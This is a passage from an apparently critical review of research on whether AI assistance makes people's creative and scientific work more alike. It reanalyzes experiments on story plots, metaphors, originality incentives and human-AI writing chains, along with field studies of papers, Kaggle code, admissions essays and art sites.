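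Similarity fell by 0.63 points with one plot (95% confidence interval for the change roughly −1.5 to 0.2) and by 0.40 points with up to five (−1.2 to 0.4), whereas in Doshi and Hauser's experiment it rose by 0.87 and 0.72 points. Neither fall is significant, so the word "increases" in the paper's title is not justified. But both intervals exclude a rise as large as Doshi and Hauser's, and the two experiments differ by more than chance would easily produce (p is about 0.002 for one plot and 0.02 for up to five).

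Personas are only one possible reason for that difference. The experiment had no group that received plots from a model without personas, and it used a newer model than Doshi and Hauser did. The researchers also moved eight people who never asked for a plot into the group without AI, which undoes part of the random assignment. Only 97 stories remained, 56 of them written with AI help. Nobody rated the stories, so the experiment can't show whether the personas preserved the gain in quality that Doshi and Hauser found.

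It is also unclear how varied the plots were. Wan and Kalman report a similarity of 0.92 within a persona and 0.20 between personas. But stories by unaided participants scored 0.91 with the same embedding model, so 0.20 would mean that adventure plots by different personas were far less alike than adventure stories by different people. The 0.92 comes from comparing single plots with an average, while the 0.20 comes from comparing averages with each other, which normally makes similarity higher. The 0.20 therefore needs checking before anyone relies on it. The journal version, *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, keeps the main conclusion and describes "some evidence" of a rise in diversity with one plot.

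### AI-written metaphors and AI-written explanations

Dong and Yakura varied which part of the work the AI did. They had 644 people complete sentences of the form "It feels like ___. This is because ___" about a boring class, disgusting food, a terrible film and a messy room. About half were native English speakers, and the others had 34 native languages among them. One group worked alone, one received five complete metaphors from GPT-4o for each topic, and one wrote a metaphor and then received five suggested explanations for it.

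The table gives the average similarity between a metaphor and the center of the other metaphors in its group, so lower numbers mean more diversity.

| Writers | No AI | AI suggests metaphors | AI suggests explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Only the suggested metaphors had a significant effect (p < 0.001; for suggested explanations, p = 0.516). The researchers conclude that people should use AI only after they have had their own ideas.

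The result for explanations was almost guaranteed, however, because people had already written the metaphor when they saw the AI's suggestions, which covered only the explanation. AI could affect a metaphor only indirectly, if help with one topic changed how someone approached the next. The suggestions did make the explanations more uniform. When Dong and Yakura analyzed the metaphors together with their explanations, responses from the group with suggested explanations were less diverse than those from people without AI (p < 0.001), and their diversity did not differ significantly from that of the group with suggested metaphors.

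Without AI, the non-native speakers' metaphors were more diverse than the native speakers', and raters found them about equally good. When the AI suggested metaphors, the diversity gap shrank from 0.024 to 0.006 and was no longer significant. Dong and Yakura write that AI "erased" the advantage, but the shrinkage was not significant either (p = 0.284), so the data do not show that AI affected the two groups differently.

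Non-native speakers with AI help could also work in their own language and have the AI translate the result, and 37% did. Their metaphors were slightly more diverse than those of non-native speakers who used English (0.421 against 0.427). Because people chose their language, the difference may reflect the kind of people who chose each one. It is also too small to support the paper's advice to think in one's own language and translate late.

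Raters scored the metaphors and explanations from 0 to 100 without knowing who had received help. The figures below are gains over working alone, and an asterisk marks the statistically significant ones.

| Writers | Help from AI | Novelty and surprise | Aptness and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | Metaphors | +4.8* | +3.1* |
| Native speakers | Explanations | +2.9* | +3.2* |
| Non-native speakers | Metaphors | +0.8 | +3.7* |
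| Non-native speakers | Explanations | about 0 | +1.5 |

Native speakers who received only explanations got higher novelty ratings for metaphors they had written themselves. Raters saw each metaphor together with its explanation, so a good explanation probably made the metaphor seem more novel. This is another case where help with wording changed a score meant to measure ideas.

Suggested metaphors raised novelty scores more for weak metaphors than for strong ones. Native speakers' scores rose by 7.5 points at the 10th percentile and 4.5 points at the 90th. The paper's claim that AI raises the floor "but not its ceiling" fits non-native speakers, whose novelty scores rose only in the bottom fifth, but it is wrong for native speakers, whose best metaphors also improved.

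### Replacing the writers with personas

If personas make a model's suggestions more varied, a model with enough personas might be able to replace a varied group of people. Dong and Yakura created a persona for each participant from facts such as age, education, native language and politics, then had GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27B do the same metaphor-writing task using these personas.

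Every simulated pool was less diverse than every human pool, including the one from people who had received metaphors from AI. Claude's was the most diverse simulated pool, but it reached only 75% of the diversity of people without AI. Every model's pool became more diverse when the personas of non-native speakers wrote in their own languages. GPT-4o mini improved most, with its similarity score falling from 0.698 to 0.606. Claude's score fell to 0.528, still well above the least diverse human group's score of about 0.45.

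The researchers call this "a structural constraint", which is a broader claim than three models and one kind of prompt can support. In Nguyen and colleagues' validation sample, ten models with personas reached 95% of human-only diversity when they wrote hypotheses without human help. The two studies differed in the task, the number of models and the source of the personas, among other things, so it isn't clear which difference explains the smaller gap.

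### Paying people to be original

People who get nothing for standing out may accept the AI's first suggestion to finish quickly. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, by Nathanael Jo and Manish Raghavan of MIT, tests whether rewards change this. In the first experiment, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the second, 400 wrote sales pitches for a digital camera. Half of them could chat freely with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Some competed for bonuses that went only to the most original entries, while others earned a bonus if their writing met a quality standard.

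In the camera experiment, AI users who competed on originality wrote more varied pitches than AI users rewarded for quality, on six of seven embedding measures. In the story experiment, the difference was mostly in the same direction but wasn't significant. The researchers calculated uncertainty by leaving out one participant at a time instead of treating pairs of texts as independent, which is more careful than most of this research.

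The reward did not cancel the effect of AI. Across both experiments, AI-assisted writing was significantly less diverse than unaided writing in 19 of 28 tests. But the AI's first full drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the final AI-assisted texts. Most people asked for at least one full draft (91% in the story experiment and 83% in the camera experiment) and then changed it.

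In the camera experiment, people who competed on originality used less of the AI's wording than those rewarded for quality. The typical share of three-word phrases that came from the AI was 67% in the originality group and 87% in the quality group. In the story experiment, people who took little text from the AI wrote stories about as varied as those of people without it. But participants decided how much to take, so people with unusual ideas may have had less use for the AI's text.

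The originality reward slightly lowered technical quality, and AI raised it. Both findings rely on scores from an AI judge, GPT-6 Luna, which the researchers compared with one person's ratings of 40 stories. AI judges can favor polished text, so the gain from AI may be overstated. The lower quality does not explain the extra diversity, because in the camera experiment the originality group's pitches were more varied even among pitches with the same quality score.

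The two reward groups also had different instructions. In the story experiment, one group imagined a competition with thousands of entries and the other imagined a first assignment in a writing class. Telling people to stand out, without paying them for it, might therefore have worked as well.

### Where a person enters an AI writing chain

Companies increasingly have AI agents do a job in stages, with a person responsible for one stage. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined which stage that should be. Each story passed through a chain of planning, drafting, and two rounds of review and revision, with a different person or a separate session of GPT-4 Turbo handling each stage. The researchers analyzed 427 story versions from 153 chains, with contributions from 333 people.

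When AI did every stage, raters gave the stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity, compared with 4.35 when people did every stage. But the AI stories were more alike, with an average distance of 0.19 between stories on the same prompt, compared with 0.53 for people's stories. Two AI chains produced nearly the same story about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for a lost daughter.

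Adding a person at one stage changed the diversity of the final stories as follows.

| The person's job | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Writing the draft | 0.28 |
| Reviewing | 0.21 |
| Revising | 0.40 |

Human review made no detectable difference, probably because the AI could ignore or absorb the comments. Human drafts started out about as varied as AI drafts based on human plans, but they lost more of that variety when the AI revised them. Human revisers preserved the most diversity because no AI changed the text after them.

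Li and colleagues recommend planning as the best compromise. They argue that it kept creativity at the AI level while human revision lowered it, but their tests don't establish this. Ratings ranged from 4.54 with human revisers to 5.33 with human reviewers, but none of these four arrangements differed significantly from each other or from AI alone. With about 24 chains per arrangement, the tests could easily miss a real loss of half a point.

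Reviewers and revisers also worked on each story twice, while planners and writers worked on it once, so the jobs differed in more than their position. The AI ran at a low temperature with the same random seed every time, which makes it likely to repeat itself when it gets the same prompt. Almost any new input from a person would therefore have increased diversity. When the researchers raised the temperature and used new seeds, or gave the AI personas, the all-AI stories became more varied but remained less varied than the human ones.

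The value of human planning fits Terwiesch and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o's product ideas varied more when a student had chosen the problem. It fits less well with Nguyen and colleagues' results, where AI ideas written up by people were more diverse than human ideas written up by AI. The human plans were at least 60 words long, so they may have constrained the AI's text more than a few short ideas could.

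Distance between the all-human chains fell by 0.11 from the first draft to the last revision, although people in different chains never saw each other's work. One reviser brought a draft that had gone off topic back to the prompt. Separate chains can therefore become more alike because everyone is responding to the same task. This might also have contributed to the decline in the control condition of Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment.

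In a word-guessing experiment, the variety of mixed groups' guesses also fell between that of people and AI. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) reports that 86% of guesses in a game were different when people worked without seeing others' guesses, 58% in mixed groups and 37% in groups of AI agents. Success at the task can't explain the AI groups' low variety. Successful groups may show less variety because guesses become more alike as they approach the target, but the AI groups' scores were relatively low.

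### Questions, suggestions and warnings

The way an AI system offers help may matter too. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) compared three ways of refining a person's first idea. Diversity fell when the AI led the process and when it offered suggestions, but not in a question-based mode. The diversity measure is flawed, though, because it compared the refined ideas with the center of the *initial* ideas. If everyone's idea had moved to the same new place, that would have counted as more diversity.

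Another approach is to warn people which ideas are common. In *Seeing the Hivemind*, Khan and Wester (2026) built a writing tool that asks a model the same question 12 times and maps the answers, marking in yellow the zone where they cluster. A slider makes the model avoid that zone, partly by subtracting a smaller model's word scores, which tend to favor predictable words, and partly by penalizing recurring phrases.

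The paper reports that the tool increased "semantic diversity" by 85% to 167%. This figure measures how far the answers moved from the model's usual answer, not how much they differed from one another. In creative tasks, the average distance between answers rose about 22%, from 0.40 to 0.49. Sixteen people rated the new answers as more useful than ordinary ones (3.60 against 3.10 out of 5) and more coherent (3.92 against 3.48). The raters wrote nothing themselves, so the test doesn't show how the tool would affect people's own ideas.

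The map is meant to steer people away from clichés, but unclear labels could lead them toward clichés instead. Before anyone explained the map, 6 of the 16 participants thought the yellow zone marked the *best* answers, and only 4 understood that it marked the common ones.

### Comparing the conflicting results

The table compares AI-assisted work with work by people who had no AI. In the study by Ashkinaze and colleagues, the comparison group saw only human ideas. "One model" means that everyone's suggestions came from the same model without different personas.

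| Study | Task | What the AI supplied | Variety of the supply | Human examples shown? | Diversity | Quality or originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashkinaze and colleagues, high exposure | Uses for objects | Four short ideas | One model, random ideas | Yes, two | Small rise, uncertain | Originality unchanged |
| Kumar and colleagues, finished ideas | Uses for objects | Seven short ideas | One model | No | No clear change | Originality unchanged |
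| Doshi and Hauser | Stories | Up to five story ideas | One model | No | Fall | Rise |
| Wan and Kalman | Stories | Up to five plots | Ten personas | No | No clear change | Not measured |
| Lee and Chung, reanalyzed by Meincke and colleagues | Toys and other products | Open chat | One model | No | Fall | Rise |
| Nguyen and colleagues, copying | Hypotheses, stories | Finished answers | One model | No | Large fall | Rise |
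| Nguyen and colleagues, shared drafting | Hypotheses, stories | First draft or final edit | One model | No | Fall | Mostly a rise |
| Nguyen and colleagues, AI ideas | Hypotheses | Short ideas | One model | No | Small rise or no change | No clear change |
| Nguyen and colleagues, AI ideas | Stories | Short ideas | One model | No | Slight fall | Not compared here |
| Dong and Yakura, metaphors | Metaphors | Metaphors and explanations | One model | No | Fall | Rise, but novelty only for native speakers |
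| Dong and Yakura, explanations | Metaphors | Explanations only | One model | No | No change in metaphors, fall with explanations | Rise for native speakers |
| Jo and Raghavan | Stories, sales pitches | Open chat, often full drafts | One model | No | Fall, smaller with an originality reward | Rise, scored by AI |
| Li and colleagues, one person in an AI chain | Stories | Every other stage | One model | No | Fall | Clear rise only with a human reviewer |

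The amount of the AI's work that ends up in the final answer fits the table better than any other factor. Diversity fell in every row where a single model wrote a large part of the text. The two possible rises and the clearest cases of no change come from experiments in which people saw short ideas and mostly wrote their own answers. Kumar and colleagues' participants could have copied the AI's ideas but largely didn't, so how people use the help seems to matter more than what they are allowed to do with it.

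This factor separates large falls in diversity from small changes better than it separates falls from rises. Doshi and Hauser's participants wrote every word themselves, and their stories still became more alike. They had received three-sentence story ideas, which determine much more of a story than a five-word phrase does. This difference fits the explanation, but the argument was made after seeing the results, and no study in the table varied the length of the ideas while holding everything else constant.

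The variety of what the AI supplies comes second. It made a large difference when people copied but very little when they wrote from ideas, and both rises in diversity occurred with a single model, so variety can't be the main reason for them. The type of task may also matter. Nguyen and colleagues found that, with the same kind of help, diversity rose for hypotheses and fell slightly for stories. Both possible rises involve answers of a sentence or less, but metaphors are just as short, and AI suggestions made those less diverse.

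The experiments in the table can't show whether mixing AI ideas with human examples helps, which Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest as a reason for their result. Their experiment is the only one in the table that showed people both, but it is also the only one with passive exposure, and its human examples came from a chain while its AI examples did not. Any of these differences could be responsible. The rise in Nguyen and colleagues' hypotheses suggests that human examples aren't necessary, but it is too small and inconsistent to settle the question.

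An experiment could show whether AI ideas themselves add variety by giving people the same number of short ideas from one of four sources: a single model, a model with many personas, other people, or a mixture of people and AI. Half of each group would write their own answers, and the other half could submit a suggestion unchanged. If, among those who wrote their own answers, people shown the mixture gave more diverse answers than people shown only human ideas, the AI ideas themselves would be adding variety.

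## Evidence from published research and everyday writing

People have more at stake when they write scientific papers, college applications and contest entries than when an experimenter asks them for uses for a tire. Researchers can also collect these texts in very large numbers, from years before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they can detect much smaller changes than they could in an experiment with a few hundred participants.

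The main drawback is that authors seldom record whether they used AI. Most studies therefore compare work from before and after ChatGPT, although authors, topics and publishing rules changed over the same years. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, shows how misleading such a comparison can be. From 2009 to 2020, an average of 0.39% of the four-word phrases in the papers appeared in more than one paper. The share was higher in every year from 2021 to 2025, reaching 0.45%, but the rise began before authors had AI tools, and the share fell back to 0.39% in 2026, when AI use was probably at its highest.

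### What scientists think of AI hypotheses about their own work

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of AI ideas in science. The researchers collected 121,640 preprints, papers that scientists post online themselves, in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted each paper's puzzle and the relevant background, and a filter removed cases that revealed the authors' hypotheses. Then 26 models proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone.

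Each paper's author received five of the AI hypotheses, chosen to differ from one another in meaning, and rated each for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue it. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. They did not rate any human hypotheses, so the study can't show whether the AI's ideas were better or worse than people's.

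AI judges preferred the AI hypotheses to the authors' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI hypotheses an average novelty of 6.67 out of 9 and the authors' 4.36. These scores deserve little trust, because no AI judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any dimension. When the researchers used semantic distance to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would find more novel, it did about as well as chance. This is a problem for field studies that estimate the novelty of papers from embeddings.

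Hypotheses from the 19 models without reasoning clustered together. Those from the seven reasoning models were more spread out, and their spread did not differ significantly from that of the human authors' hypotheses. Most comparisons of AI and human ideas have been less favorable to AI, but the human benchmark here is unusual. Each puzzle comes from a paper with only one team of authors, so the study can't show whether ten scientists given the same puzzle would differ more than ten models do. The researchers instead measured each hypothesis's distance and direction from its puzzle, and compared the spread of these shifts.

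The AI hypotheses rarely included a *null hypothesis*, which predicts that something has no effect. Authors proposed one in 0.8% of the papers, and every model did so less often. In 90.6% of the cases where authors predicted no effect, none of the models did. Embeddings may barely reflect this gap, since "coffee affects sleep" and "coffee does not affect sleep" share a topic and nearly all their words. A set of hypotheses can therefore look as varied as a human set while lacking a type of idea that people sometimes propose.

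The ratings also show which AI ideas are likely to enter research. A one-point rise in a hypothesis's rated probability was associated with a 0.31-point rise in willingness to pursue it, compared with 0.12 points for a one-point rise in rated novelty. Scientists were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated these less novel. They all knew the hypotheses came from AI, which may have affected their answers.

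Bao and colleagues suggest that such preferences could narrow science even if the AI's ideas are varied. Research would narrow only if scientists in different places favored the same ideas, such as safe bets or topics with plenty of data. Scientists who each prefer ideas close to their own work would remain as far apart as before.

### Has research become narrower?

To look for such a change, Bao and colleagues analyzed 38,863,847 papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. A program called SPECTER2, designed for scientific text, turned each title and abstract into an embedding of 768 numbers. For each field and year, the researchers calculated three things:

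- The *center* is the average of all the embeddings, and its *drift* is its distance from the 2010 center.
- The *radius* is the average straight-line distance from the papers to the center.
- The *knowledge extension* is the year's radius divided by the previous year's, so a value below 1 means that the field has contracted.

The centers of both fields moved faster after 2022, especially in medicine. The radius in medicine grew briefly and then shrank. According to the paper's abstract, "the field's" spread contracted, but the detailed results describe this only in medicine.

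The radius can shrink even if no one abandons an idea. Suppose 100 papers lie an average of 10 units from the center, and 50 new papers appear 6 units away. If the center doesn't move, the radius falls from 10 to 8.7, even though all the original research continues. The radius also covers a whole field, so it mostly reflects which topics people study. It doesn't measure whether two teams with the same question now give more similar answers.

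The researchers also counted abstracts without a null statement, meaning a statement such as "the treatment made no difference". The share of these abstracts had been declining but rose after 2022, more sharply in medicine. To check whether AI editing was responsible, the researchers had a model polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019, and the share of null statements did not change. Simple polishing therefore can't fully explain the missing null statements, but the test doesn't show whether polishing also moves abstracts closer together in embedding space.

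Bao and colleagues call this analysis descriptive and say that causal claims would require data on who used AI. Their main evidence for a link to ChatGPT is the timing and the larger change in medicine, where AI research is more common. But comparing only two fields is weak evidence, and the pandemic had just redirected much medical research. Medical studies also take years, so researchers chose the questions for many 2023 papers before ChatGPT existed. AI could have changed how those papers were written, but not the original ideas.

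Comparing groups of authors over the same years removes some of these problems. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) divided 13,847 articles by whether the first author's institution was in an English-dominant country. After 2022, the semantic novelty of abstracts from other countries fell relative to that of abstracts from English-dominant countries. Heavier reliance on AI by authors writing in a second language could explain this, but the study didn't observe AI use and reports a difference between groups, not an effect of AI.

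There is also some evidence that research has become narrower without becoming better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) summarizes a study of submissions to a major academic journal, in which Gartenberg and colleagues argue that the pressure to publish leads researchers to use AI to write more papers, with poorer writing and a narrower range of topics. I, Science's *AI is writing more in science* seems to describe the same study. It reports that writing scores were stable from 2013 to 2022 and then fell, and that the fall was correlated with AI use.

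### When wording converges but ideas don't

Burtch's own study is about Kaggle, a website where people compete to write the program that makes the best predictions from a set of data. Everyone in a contest works on the same problem, which makes their solutions easier to compare than papers on different subjects. The study covers 61,565 public submissions to 285 contests from 2019 to mid-2026 and excludes those marked as copies of other people's code.

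Many of these programs need a starting number, or *seed*, for their random steps. Almost any number will do, but programmers have long liked 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. By May 2026, 91.9% of the submissions that set a seed used 42. That share grew by 0.31 percentage points a month before ChatGPT and by about 1.2 points a month afterward, about four times as fast. Burtch gives the later rate as 0.92, but that figure is the increase over the earlier rate.

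Burtch measured wording and approach separately to find out whether people's methods also converged. The wording measure compares the words and pairs of words in the code. The approach measure uses embeddings from a model trained to recognize what code does. In a test on artificial examples, the approach measure grouped programs that used the same method under different variable names, while the wording measure grouped programs that shared names but used different methods.

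The table shows how far each measure departed from its earlier trend over the 42 months after ChatGPT's release, as a share of its level at release. The figures are Burtch's monthly estimates multiplied by 42, with 95% intervals in parentheses. *Effective rank*, which is closely related to the Vendi score, estimates how many independent directions the submissions vary in.

| Measure of diversity | Wording | Approach |
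|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | −9% (−16% to −3%) | −5% (−16% to +5%) |
| Effective rank | −20% (−30% to −10%) | +7% (−3% to +18%) |

Wording clearly became more alike. Burtch finds no evidence that approaches did, but the distance measure alone is inconclusive because its interval includes a fall as large as the one in wording. The effective rank is more convincing because it nearly rules out a loss of more than 3%.

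Burtch also used the style of code comments to estimate how much of each contest's code came from AI. Contests with 10 percentage points more AI code had wording that was 0.017 closer and approaches that were 0.009 closer, and both differences were statistically significant. AI may therefore have made approaches slightly more alike after all.

The wording converged most in variable names and in routine steps such as loading data and drawing charts, but the choice of machine-learning method did not converge. Burtch attributes this to people telling the AI which method they want and leaving the details to it. That explanation fits the experiments in which diversity fell most when the AI wrote most of the answer. Kaggle also rewards people for finding something that others have missed, so approaches could converge more in ordinary programming jobs.

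The study doesn't measure whether AI made the solutions better, but it does suggest that similarity has a downside. Kaggle shows contestants their scores on one part of the test data and decides the final ranking on another part. In contests with more similar submissions, scores dropped more from the first part to the second, perhaps because everyone had made the same mistakes. This is only a correlation, so similarity may not have caused the larger drops.

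Other evidence also shows that AI can make style more uniform while mostly preserving content. Nature Asia reports that Zhivar Sourati and colleagues had three models rewrite thousands of texts by people. Variation in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%, but 87% of the rewrites scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to the original. The models included GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, which are now old.

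### When ideas converge but words don't

College application essays seem to have changed in the opposite way. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, compared personal statements by 372,793 applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words but expressed less varied ideas, both within and between essays. Raters nevertheless found the later essays more creative.

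This is consistent with the Kaggle results, which measured how much one person's wording differed from another's. In research on writing, lexical diversity usually means the range of words within a single text, so applicants can all use a wide vocabulary and still tell the same story. Applicants may also leave more to the AI than Kaggle contestants do, for example by asking a chatbot what to write about.

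Of the field studies here, this one comes closest to the usual laboratory result of higher ratings and less variety. But the higher ratings may not mean better ideas. Moon and colleagues attribute them to more varied vocabulary, which outweighed the effect of less varied ideas even when raters considered many essays together.

The researchers also ran three controlled experiments, in which using AI produced the same combination of varied words and similar ideas. AI can therefore cause such a change, but the experiments don't show how much of the change in real essays was due to AI. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, an earlier version of the study, reports that the essays came from four US universities and that the shifts were especially large among racial and linguistic minorities. In June 2023, the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions, which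 may have changed what these applicants in particular chose to write about.

If researchers estimated AI use for each essay, they could compare essays from the same year, which would help to separate the two causes. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026) estimates AI use in admissions essays from their word patterns and relates these estimates to predicted chances of admission.

### After the tool is gone

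If people learn from AI, their ideas should stay better after they stop using it, though their ideas may also stay more alike if they pick up its habits. Ghauri's (2026) blog post *AI makes you more creative. Until you stop* describes an analysis of 419,000 papers in which writers who used AI published more and in higher-ranked journals. According to the post, creativity fell below its original level when the researchers took the AI away, leaving a "creativity scar". The papers can't show this drop because nobody took AI away from the people who wrote them, so testing for it would require an experiment.

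*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 61 college students. Every day for a week, the students listed uses for an object and solved a product-design problem. From day 2 to day 6, half could use ChatGPT with GPT-4, which is now an old model. Everyone worked without ChatGPT on days 1 and 7, and again about a month later.

ChatGPT greatly raised novelty scores while it was available. On day 6, its users scored 39.8 on the uses task, compared with 14.8 for the other group. Each score is the sum of the ratings for all of a person's ideas, so a longer list scores higher even if its ideas are no better. On day 7, without ChatGPT, the scores were 17.6 and 13.0, and the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.053).

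The former ChatGPT users showed no sign of falling below people who had never had the tool. On day 30, the text reports no significant difference in novelty, but one table shows the former users ahead (p = 0.038). In either case, the experiment shows that most of the benefit disappeared, not that the students became less creative than before.

The former ChatGPT users' ideas did remain more alike. The average cosine similarity was about the same in both groups on day 1 (0.35 for the future ChatGPT users and 0.36 for the others), but on day 30 it was 0.39 for the former users and 0.33 for the others. Liu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001 or less, which is believable only if their test treated people, not pairs of ideas, as independent. The result also comes from a single object, a sponge. Kumar and colleagues found such an aftereffect when AI supplied strategies but not when it supplied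 finished ideas, so the effect may depend on the kind of help.

### More variety without better work

Few field studies show the pattern that Ashkinaze and colleagues reported, and some show nearly the reverse. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) describes a crowdsourcing challenge in which people working alone proposed more novel solutions, while solutions made with AI scored higher on feasibility and value.

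In *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) compared artists on art websites who used image generators with similar artists who didn't. The AI users contributed more novel works in total, but a smaller share of their works was novel. For example, an artist who goes from 10 novel pictures out of 100 to 18 out of 300 has added to the range of art on the site, although the novel share has fallen from 10% to 6%. The AI users' gain in novel works came entirely from making more pictures. At first, a small group of artists produced most of it, but novel work came from a more varied group after the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download.

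In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied artists on Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art, who mostly did not use AI. After a major image generator appeared, illustrators who faced more competition from AI images avoided the tags that were popular for those images and drew characters from a wider range of franchises. Illustrations also received fewer bookmarks. On the surface, the work became more varied without getting better, and this happened among people who saw AI work rather than used it.

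But the cause was probably different. Kim and colleagues interpret the wider range as a way of spreading risk, so the illustrators may have been avoiding the AI images instead of drawing ideas from them. The study also measured the range of each illustrator's work, not the diversity of all their work combined. And bookmarks measure attention, so the illustrations may have been as good as before while AI images drew viewers away.
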